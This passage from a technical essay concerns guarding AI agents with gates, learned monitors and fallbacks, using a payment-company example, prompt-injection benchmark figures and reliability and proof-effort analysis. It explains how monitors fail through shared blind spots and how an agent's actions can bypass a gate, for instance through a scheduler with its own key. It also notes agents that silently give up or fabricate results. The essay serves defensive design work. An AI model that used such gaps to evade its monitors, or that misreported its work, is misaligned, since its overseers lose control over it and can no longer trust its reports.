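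On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for planted instructions, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. When the researchers made KAIROS refuse everything the policy could not settle, task completion fell to 42.7% and security did not measurably improve.

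KAIROS did worse on harder tests. When an attacker kept rewriting its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. An agent protected by KAIROS completed 37.1% of open-ended tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% for an unprotected agent, because later steps sometimes depended on actions that KAIROS was holding.

These tests use simulated tools, so the researchers connected KAIROS to named tool calls instead of the file and network operations it would check in practice. The results are therefore good evidence for holding doubtful actions, but they don't show how well KAIROS judges actions when it has less information about them.

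How much information a guard gets depends on where engineers put it. A guard on keystrokes and clicks would receive every action a browser agent takes, but a click's position does not show whether it posts a comment or deletes a project. Named tool calls are much easier to write rules about, but an agent might write a script that acts without making one. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues favour checking HTTP messages, the requests a browser sends to websites. The website receives a recognisable request to delete a project whatever clicks the agent uses.

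Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that their guard loses some information about what an action means because it works with files and network requests, and they see checks on tool calls as complementary. The payment company can use both. Its gate can check edits, commands and deployments, which engineers know how to write rules for, while the operating system blocks anything leaving by another route.

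The inventory still needs to list each exception. For example, KAIROS logs traffic between the agent and the company that runs its model but always lets it through, on the assumption that this company is not helping the attacker.

### When the guard stops working

If a guard crashes or takes too long to answer, the system can fail closed, refusing every action, or fail open, letting every action through. SoundGate, the broker and KAIROS fail closed. When Khan killed SoundGate mid-session, the next action did not run. After a restart, SoundGate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. KAIROS treats an unreadable answer from its reviewing model as a refusal.

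He and Yu's broker checks every five seconds whether anyone has revoked existing approvals, and it refuses all changes if it loses contact with the revocation service for more than five seconds. Otherwise an attacker could cut the connection and keep using a revoked certificate. A crash during a change is harder to handle, because the broker may be unable to determine whether the change happened. After restarting, it checks the target system. If the outcome is still unclear, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent has to request approval again. The broker made no duplicate changes in 50 simulated crashes.

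Failing closed is safer when waiting does little harm and a bad action would be hard to undo. Suppose the payment company's gate is down for an hour and the agent proposes 40 edits in that time. If one edit in 200 is forbidden, as is normal, failing open would let through 0.2 forbidden edits on average, while failing closed would delay all 40 edits by up to an hour. The 0.2 estimate could be far too low if an attacker caused the outage to get a particular edit through.

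Failing open is safer when blocking actions is more dangerous than allowing them. If the computer that protects an F-16 from hitting the ground crashes, the pilot still needs working controls. For the same reason, an electronically locked fire exit should unlock when the power fails.

At the payment company, the agent's changes should stop when the gate is down. The fallback still has to be able to revoke the agent's credentials, so revocation must not need the gate's approval. Engineers also need a way to repair the service during an outage, including one caused by an update to the gate. He and Yu provide an emergency route for people, with credentials that agents never hold and an alert each time someone uses it. Without one, engineers under pressure may switch off the gate for everyone, including the agent.

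### Testing every new tool, permission and sub-agent

Coverage can fall even if nobody has changed a line of the guard, because the guarded system may have gained a new way to act. Engineers should run the same test whenever they give it a new tool, a new permission or a sub-agent, meaning another agent to which it can pass work:

1. List everything the addition can change outside the agent's own environment, when each change would happen and which channel it would use.
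2. List the credentials the addition uses. Remove any that work without the guard's involvement.
3. Try a harmless, labelled action on each channel without going through the guard, and confirm that it fails. Then try it through the guard, and confirm that it works and appears in the guard's log.
4. Use the addition to request something the policy forbids, and confirm that the guard recognises and refuses it.
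5. Turn off the guard and try again. Nothing should take effect.
6. Trigger the fallback while the addition has work in progress. The work should stop within the time the safety claim allows.

Engineers should test a sub-agent in the environment where it will run, because restrictions on the main agent's computer don't affect a sub-agent on another machine.

Suppose the payment company gives its agent a scheduler for overnight jobs, such as deleting expired login sessions. The agent's request to create a job goes through the gate, but in step 1 the engineers notice that the deletion itself happens at 2 a.m., when the scheduler runs the job. In step 2 they find that the scheduler has its own permanent key to the live database.

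In step 3, the engineers schedule a job that adds one labelled row to an empty test table. The row appears overnight, but the gate's log shows only that the job was created, not that it was checked when it ran. Step 6 also fails. The engineers trigger the fallback at 6 p.m. and it revokes the agent's credentials, but the job still runs eight hours later with the scheduler's key. The company's claim is now false, although the gate's 2,000 lines haven't changed.

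To fix this, the company takes away the scheduler's permanent key. Each job now has to go back to the gate just before it runs. The gate checks that the script is still the one it approved and issues a key for that job alone.

The engineers could also have the gate check that the database has not changed in relevant ways since approval, as He and Yu's broker does. In He and Yu's simulated workload, the strictest version of that check rejected 4.2% of requests, so some harmless jobs would need a second approval. Finally, the engineers change the fallback script so that it also cancels all waiting jobs. They then have to repeat the whole test because the repair added code to both the gate and the fallback.

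## Deciding how large the guard may grow

The scheduler repair closed a real gap, but it made the gate and the fallback longer. Someone will propose another addition with an equally good reason, and whoever approves it needs a way to weigh what it catches against its effect on the parts everyone already relies on.

### Reliability, complexity and effort

Sha (2001) offers a simple model for such decisions. The article asks whether a team should build several different versions of a program or spend its whole budget on one, and the model rests on three postulates:

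- **Complexity breeds bugs.** Other things being equal, a more complex program is harder to make reliable.
- **Bugs are not equal.** Developers fix the obvious ones quickly, and the last few take far more effort.
- **Budgets are finite.** Effort spent on one version is not available for another.

If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for a time t without failing is R = exp(−λt). By the first postulate, λ rises with complexity, C. By the second, λ falls as development effort, E, rises, but each extra unit of effort achieves less. The simplest rate that behaves this way is λ = kC/E, where k is a constant that sets the scale. Therefore

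R = exp(−kCt/E).

The third postulate comes in when someone compares two designs, because the effort in each has to add up to the same total.

Suppose k is 0.1 a year. One version of complexity 1, built with the full budget of 1, survives a year with probability exp(−0.1), or 0.905. Suppose instead that three teams each build a version with a third of the budget, and the system follows the majority. Each version survives the year with probability r = exp(−0.3) = 0.741. The system works if at least two of the three survive, which has probability 3r² − 2r³ = 0.833. The voting system is less reliable than the single version, even assuming the versions fail independently.

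The result changes if a test can recognise a correct output, because the system then needs only one good version. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's article, gives the formula 1 − (1 − r)³, which comes to 0.983 here. But the formula assumes a perfect test, and people would have to trust that test too.

A simple fallback, with complexity 0.1 and effort 1, does better still, surviving the year with probability 0.990. If its complexity grows to 0.5 without more effort, that probability falls to 0.951, so the chance of failure rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Getting back to 0.990 would take five times the original effort.

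The advantage of a simple backup grows with time. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's, compares designs over 15 years, this time giving every version a full budget. The formula gives a single version a 0.22 chance of lasting that long. Three voting versions have a 0.13 chance, because by then at least two have probably failed, making the majority wrong. A single version with a backup of complexity 0.1 has a 0.89 chance, provided the switch between them works.

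This is a model, not a measured law. The postulates determine whether reliability rises or falls, but not by how much. A rate of kC²/E would satisfy them equally well, and the growing fallback's reliability would then fall from 0.999 to 0.975. Nobody has measured k for an AI safeguard either. Based on the model, an approver can still reasonably demand that anyone who wants to make a trusted part more complex also say who will do the extra checking.

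Complexity here means what Sha calls logical complexity, not length. Foo describes it as the number of steps needed to verify that a program is correct. It grows with the number of cases a tester has to consider, so a hundred lines that write a log entry may add less complexity than a three-line exception to the gate's rules. Reusing a component that someone has already verified adds none.

### What the evidence says about size

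Length is still easier to count, and the number of faults roughly follows it. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites one earlier estimate that averaged six faults per thousand lines, with a best case of 0.5 to 1, and another of between one and three. At those rates, the payment company's 2,000-line gate contains between one and twelve faults, and the 90,000 lines of libraries beneath it contain between 45 and 540. The twelvefold range suggests that careful work can make up for a good deal of growth, as the E in Sha's formula implies.

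Bellovin (2020) says that security code is just as likely to have bugs as ordinary code. One example is a serious database flaw in an open-source server for YubiKeys, a brand of hardware login key.

Whether the defect rate rises with program size is less clear. Foresight Institute's *Do the math* reports a study of Java programs from the Eclipse project in which the largest 20% contained over 60% of the bugs. But the largest 20% may also contain over 60% of the code, so this figure alone doesn't show that larger programs have a higher defect rate.

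Biggs and colleagues examined how much of a system's code has to be trusted. An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the machine. Linux puts most of its services there, about 26 million lines in all, so a flaw in an obscure device driver can compromise the whole system. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and runs drivers and file systems as separate programs with limited powers. The L4 family of microkernels grew from 6,000 to 9,000 lines in twenty years.

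The researchers took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical by late 2017. For each one, they asked what it would have done to a security-critical application if the same features had run on a microkernel. Two of them judged each flaw separately and the third settled disagreements. They could classify 112:

| With a microkernel, the flaw | Share of flaws |
|---|---|
| Could not have affected the application | 29% |
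| Could not have affected it if the microkernel was also formally verified | A further 11% |
| Could only have shut down one service | 17% |
| Could have exposed or corrupted some data, but not taken over the system | 38% |
| Would have been just as bad | 4% |

By this count, 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. The study is a thought experiment, since nobody built the alternative system and counted the new flaws it introduced. It also assumes that the application protects itself, for instance by encrypting its files. Heiser helped create seL4, the verified microkernel that serves as the model. The effect would still be large if the true figure were well below 96%.

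The microkernel gets this result without removing or fixing the faulty drivers, because fewer things depend on them. For the payment company, a thousand new lines in a separate program that holds no keys are a much smaller concern than a thousand new lines inside the gate.

What code has the power to do can matter more than its length or position. One of the flaws that a microkernel would not have helped with was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared hardware connection, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the startup software that runs before the kernel.

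Organisations could tolerate thousands of undiscovered bugs partly because finding one took skilled work. The essay *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* builds on an argument by Dino Dai Zovi, a security engineer. If AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, all unnecessary exposed code becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. A company that could once take five years to shrink an oversized trusted part may now have six months.

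If all failures come from attacks and AI raises k tenfold, to 1 a year, Sha's formula gives the fallback of complexity 0.1 a 0.905 probability of surviving the year, and the one of complexity 0.5 a probability of 0.607. Growing from 0.1 to 0.5 would then lower the probability of survival by about thirty percentage points, compared with about four at the original k.

Dai Zovi assumes the tenfold figure rather than measuring it. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but this helps small guards most. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Defenders have a fair chance of finding every serious flaw in 2,000 lines, but are less likely to do so in 90,000 lines of other people's code.

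### Measuring a monitor that nobody can read

None of this carries over to a learned monitor. The code that runs the payment company's monitor might be a few hundred lines long, but its behaviour comes from 8 billion parameters. A model with 4 billion would not be half as hard to verify, because nobody can verify either model by reading it. The smaller model might be worse at the job.

Engineers can measure how often the monitor fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out how to do this for protection systems such as those that shut down nuclear reactors. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to respond. The demand profile gives the probability, P(x), of each possible demand x, and the failure set, D_F, contains all the demands that the system handles wrongly. The probability of failure on demand is then

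pfd = Σ P(x), summed over every x in D_F.

Nobody can list D_F for a learned monitor or most other software, but engineers can estimate the sum by testing the system on demands like those it will meet in use. The software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to achieve a pfd of 1 in 10,000. The regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable. Supporting a pfd of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 representative tests without a failure, and supporting 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Testing soon becomes impractical beyond that, as Butler and Finelli argue for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

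Tests need to be representative because, as Littlewood and colleagues stress, a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) provides an example from a learned monitor, a classifier for unsafe prompts built on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained three versions, each on a different collection of prompts, and tested every version on all three collections. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The version trained on a collection called WildGuardMix scored 88.9 on that collection but 69.3 on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7 there and 73.8 on WildGuardMix.

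So the payment company needs test edits from its own agent, including enough harmful ones to estimate how many the monitor misses. It needs a new set whenever the agent changes, because a new agent produces a different mix of edits.

The number of channels a monitor reads and the number of things it can change are also easy to count. A monitor that reads proposed edits, log messages and the agent's explanations gives the agent three ways to influence it. Bellovin describes a Microsoft metric, the relative attack surface quotient, that roughly counts a program's input channels, and notes that some channels are easier to exploit than others. The monitor should not be able to change anything.

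### What a second or fifth monitor adds

A team that is unhappy with one monitor's miss rate will usually want to add more monitors. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless edits and misses 20% of harmful ones, and the gate holds an edit whenever any monitor flags it. If the monitors err independently, going from one to five raises the chance of holding a harmless edit from 0.5% to 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, and lowers the chance of missing a harmful one from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

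Now suppose that a tenth of harmful edits fool every monitor, perhaps because they use a technique that was in nobody's training data. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so it misses one in nine of the remaining edits. However many monitors the company adds, at least 10% of harmful edits get through:

| Monitors | Harmless edits held | Harmful edits missed, independent errors | Harmful edits missed, shared blind spot |
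|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 10.0% |

At 40 edits an hour, the payment company's agent proposes roughly 1,000 a day. If five of those are harmful, the second monitor stops about one more harmful edit every two days but also holds five more harmless edits each day. With the shared blind spot, the next three monitors together stop one more harmful edit every 18 days and hold about 15 more harmless ones each day, or some 265 harmless edits held for each additional harmful one stopped. The team would not notice how high this ratio is if it calculated the benefit from the column for independent errors.

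The 10% is also an average over whatever edits arise, so it won't hold against an adversary who discovers the blind spot and uses it every time.

### How far errors are shared

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. Software engineers proposed it in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, without communicating with one another, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and found that versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of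 the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in particular geometric calculations.

Extra versions may still be useful despite the experiment's results. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) argues that they improve reliability, but by much less than would justify their cost. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that each further version used to cost about as much as the first, but people can now use language models to generate many versions cheaply.

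In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They generated programs with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

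Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, a typical group would have failed on less than one case in a million. Someone who relied on the independence formula would have correctly expected an improvement but overestimated its size by a factor of several hundred.

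Language models that judge text show the same pattern. Researchers often summarise it with an effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge. For anything in between, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many judges join.

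In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels for online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
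|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations of several models | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Buying monitors from different companies helps less than it sounds, because their errors still tend to coincide. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Among leading models, Hossain and colleagues found practically the same correlation between companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40). Better models do not solve the problem either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than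 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

Monitors of different kinds offer more. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open one correlated at only 0.07. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel in the table was right 71% of the time by majority vote, compared with 68% for the three leading models, although the three did slightly better on a general test. People may differ even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three well-known models correlated at 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

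Effective votes measure how much information a panel provides when someone averages its answers. A gate that holds an edit on any single objection depends instead on how often every monitor is wrong at once. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a better result for a panel of 15 models, at least one of which was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Acting on any objection therefore makes better use of a panel than voting does, but the monitors' false alarms add up. Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the models, so a guard would probably face a higher share of cases that every monitor gets wrong.

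The payment company can measure shared errors directly. Suppose it has 1,000 edits that people have labelled as harmful, and its present monitor misses 200 of them. It is considering two candidates for a second monitor. Candidate A catches 80% of the full set but only 20 of those 200, while candidate B catches 50% of the full set but 90 of the 200. If their false-alarm rates are equal, the company should choose B, even though it catches fewer harmful edits on its own, because adding B would cut the miss rate from 20% to 11%, while adding A would cut it only to 18%.

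### Large monitors under a small veto

Someone could accept all of this and still object to keeping the guard small. A short program can check which file an edit changes, but not whether the edit is harmful. On this view, a larger monitor that catches more harmful edits is safer, even if nobody can verify it.

Current results support the objection. In the comparison of prompt classifiers, two small models with 22 million and 86 million parameters had F1 scores of 7.7 and 8.5 on a collection called AEGIS2.0. The 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on that collection scored 88.0. Size does not explain the whole gap, since the small models' makers built them to detect attempts to manipulate a model, not harmful content in general. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, finds a similar limit in monitors that take only microseconds per step. A check for unfinished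 work caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently given up. A check on the form of tool results raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the corrupted results that Dubey had planted. But these monitors caught only one of three fabrications, and detecting a plausible but wrong value required an outside source for comparison.

However, large classifiers are not dependable enough to take over. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them and found that some let through a lot of unsafe content, others refused a lot of safe content, and only a few struck a reasonable balance. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents one such classifier, warns that a good benchmark score does not guarantee safety in open-ended use. It recommends using these models within a wider system that includes human oversight, logs and a way to appeal.

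The usual reply to the objection is to use both a small core and larger monitors. The core keeps the final veto, and the monitors may add refusals but never grant permission, as in AgentKernel's way of combining permissions. If engineers have shown that the core never allows what the policy file forbids, that result holds however many monitors are added, even if an attacker completely controls one. Bloomfield and Rushby envisage a similar layered arrangement, where guards that use AI have simpler guards behind them, down to conventional components that engineers can fully assure.

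The core has to stay small enough for people to check in full, and the effort spent checking it has to grow with its complexity. Monitors can be as large as they need to be, because their size does not weaken what the core guarantees. The company's other promise, that no edit will expose customer records, still depends on the monitors, so the company can support it with a measured miss rate but not a proof.

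The rule is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the payment company lets edits with a very low risk score skip the managers' review. The monitor now grants permission, which makes its 8 billion parameters part of the core, even though nobody has touched the gate's veto. The same happens if engineers delete a rule from the policy file because "the monitor covers that now", or if they let the monitor correct an edit and pass it on.

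The monitor should return one of two fixed values to the gate, "refuse" or "no objection", and send its reasons to a person. If the gate reads the monitor's explanation, text that the agent has influenced reaches the most trusted code in the system. The gate also has to fail closed when a monitor does not answer, so monitor outages block it. A gate that needs an answer from one monitor with 99.9% availability is blocked for about nine hours a year. If it needs answers from five such monitors, and they go down at different times, it is blocked for about 44 hours.

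### When a refusal does harm

Refusing is often only safer than allowing an action, though the arrangement assumes it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby count a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure that still carries some loss. At the payment company, the loss could be the harm the safeguard exists to prevent. Suppose a fault is showing customers one another's records, and the agent proposes a fix. The fix changes the code that displays customer records, and the monitor has learned to treat changes to that code as dangerous. If the gate holds the fix for two hours, the leak lasts two hours longer.

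An urgent route to a human reviewer solves that case if the reviewer is paying attention. With five monitors and the shared blind spot, the managers would receive about 29 held edits a day, of which 25 would be harmless. After a few months, they may start to approve edits without reading them. Harmful edits that the monitors caught would then go through with a manager's approval after a short delay.

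Monitors may restrict only what the guarded system does. They must not be able to block the fallback, for the same reason that revoking the agent's credentials must not need the gate's approval. A monitor's alarm alone should not trigger the fallback either, because restoring last week's build on a false alarm could bring back a security hole that the agent has since fixed.

In practice, the managers' time limits how many monitors the company can use. Suppose they can properly examine 15 held edits a day. Two monitors hold about 14 a day, including both harmless and harmful edits, and a third would raise the total to about 19. To add the third, the company would have to retire one of the others, reduce the monitors' false alarms, or find more reviewers.

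## Working out what evidence survives a change

When the payment company retires or adds a monitor to stay within its managers' available time, the resulting safeguard is untested. The existing reviews, tests and years of use all come from the previous version. Some of that evidence no longer applies, but discarding all of it after every edit would make changes impractical. A computer can find the steps of a proof that no longer hold, but somebody has to estimate how much of a test record still counts.

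### Re-proving a changed program

The best figures on how much work a proof takes come from seL4, the verified microkernel that Biggs and colleagues used as their model. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe writing an exact specification of the kernel and proving, with a computer checking every step, that its 8,700 lines of C always follow it. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code are correct. The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to build and the proof took about 20, including nine spent on general tools.

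The kernel kept changing while the team worked on the proof, so they could report what different changes cost:

| Change | Size | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that leave behaviour the same | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to size |
| A system call that runs a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and build | Under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
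| Reply capabilities, single-use permissions to answer a message | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

Relative to its size, the last change took roughly five times as much effort as the one above it. The difference comes from the invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them, and establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof.

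An invariant takes a lot of work to prove because everything the kernel does has to preserve it. Suppose the kernel stores waiting programs in a linked list, and an invariant requires every link to point to the right neighbour. Only a few functions use the list, but a stray write anywhere else could corrupt it, so the proof has to show that no part of the kernel makes such a write.

The new system call needed little proof work because it only combined operations that the team had already verified. Reply capabilities broke existing assumptions, because the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under controlled conditions and now had to do so on the fly. The team had to prove that those conditions held in many new places. Where they didn't, the team had to write special-case proofs, or change invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel.

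Klein, Andronick and colleagues later measured a related effect in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. In six verification projects, the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement relied on. Effort grew in proportion to length, so a statement that relies on twice as many definitions would take about four times the work to prove. The pattern held well in only about 50 of some 200 published proof collections, but those 50 were mostly about software.

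An approver should therefore ask which invariants a change affects before asking how many lines it has. After the payment company's scheduler repair, for example, each overnight job passes through the gate twice, once when the agent creates it and again just before it runs. If other code relies on the log having exactly one decision for every action, a repair of a few lines has broken an invariant that the whole safeguard depends on.

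### How the cost has fallen

By 2021 the seL4 proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to a million and covered three processor architectures. Klein and Kolanski (2021) explain in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* how their team keeps the proofs working. They automate routine steps and hide details behind general definitions, so a detail can change without breaking the proofs that use it. A server rechecks the proofs after every change and records which version of the proofs applies to which version of the code. These methods help least when a change breaks one of the general definitions. Updating the proof software can also break proofs, even if the kernel stays the same.

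At the seL4 Summit (2025), Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. For one new platform, the existing proofs held without any work from proof engineers.

AI has since reduced the labour much further. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed language models failing on a seL4 theorem that experts had proved in three steps. The models often misused a standard proof command or cited lemmas that did not exist.

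By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had proved, without expert help, all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software with 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand. If the same ratio applied to reply capabilities, the person-year would shrink to between one and three weeks. That is only a guess, because Philipp's agents wrote new software rather than repairing an old proof.

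Some broken proofs are easy to repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) examined proofs that stopped working after someone reorganised the program. Replacing a single name fixed 109 of the 139 failures where the researchers could try it.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a harder repair. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. It sorts objects by age, and its original proof assumed that no older object points to a younger one. That was true until an extension let programs alter objects after creating them.

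Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed a new invariant that lets older objects point to younger ones if the collector has recorded each such pointer. Wang judged this condition correct, Codex repaired the proofs, and the main theorem passed the computer check. A later audit found that the old assumption was still among the conditions linking the C program's specification to that theorem. With the assumption left in, every proof step would have been valid, but the result would not have covered the behaviour the extension was meant to allow.

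Wang's use of Codex shows what people still have to do once AI can write the proof, though Wang did not measure whether it saved time. Proof software rejects a faulty argument but accepts a sound argument for the wrong claim, so the approver needs to compare the old and new versions of the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. These are far shorter than the proof. Philipp found that tests against known answers, trials with other software or human review caught some defects that proof software had missed.

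### How many tests a failure rate takes

Most of the payment company's evidence comes from tests. A safeguard with a pfd of p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So about 3/p tests without a failure support a pfd below p with 95% confidence. This gives the figures of 3,000 tests for 0.001 and 30,000 for 0.0001. For 99% confidence, about 4.6/p tests are needed.

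On a strict view, evidence from past use no longer counts after any change. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded". They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

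Starting again is feasible for a pfd of 0.001 but hopeless for the rates that some industries require. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Critical aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch such a system run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

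Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help either. For one experimental program, they estimated that the trend would reach the target after 23 fixes, and that finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years.

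Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The payment company's gate is closer to this case, because it receives about five forbidden edits a day and could check 30,000 in under an hour at a tenth of a second each. Finding 30,000 forbidden edits that resemble real ones would be harder, since the agent would take 16 years to produce that many.

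Engineers can also avoid needing such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.0001 for safety-critical software. Plants that need more protection add separate safety mechanisms.

### How much of the old record carries over

People who replace a component usually believe the new one is at least as good, and some safety rules depend on that belief. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much that belief should count as evidence. Let p be the pfd of the old version and c the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse.

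With probability c, the new pfd is at most p. With probability 1 − c, the new version is worse, and the assessor has said nothing about how much worse. It could fail on every demand, which is a pfd of 1. The expected pfd of the new version is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If p is 0.0001 and c is 0.99, the bound is 0.000099 + 0.01, or about 0.0101. An assessor who is 99% sure that the change did no harm may therefore have to accept an expected pfd about a hundred times the old one. Almost all of the bound comes from the 1% doubt, so a better record from before the change would hardly lower it. To keep the bound under 0.001, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

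This is a worst case, and a few tests quickly rule out most of it. A version that failed on every demand would fail the first test, and one that failed half the time would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing ten. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the bound for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old pfd was no higher than 0.001. Their formulas give these results:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 10 tests passed | 1,000 tests passed | 10,000 tests passed |
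|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes, because a version that is "no worse" than the old one may be exactly as good, and the assessor has claimed nothing better than 0.001 for the old version.

An assessor can get below that floor if there is reason to think the old version was much better than 0.001, and perhaps had no faults. If the assessor gives that an even chance and is 90% sure the new version is no worse, 10,000 tests lower the bound to 0.000037. An assessor might be able to justify those beliefs for a short gate that two engineers have read line by line, but could not for a monitor with 8 billion parameters.

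Littlewood and colleagues prove that, even when the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic for the assessor to start with the old version's record, as if it belonged to the new one, and update it with the new test results.

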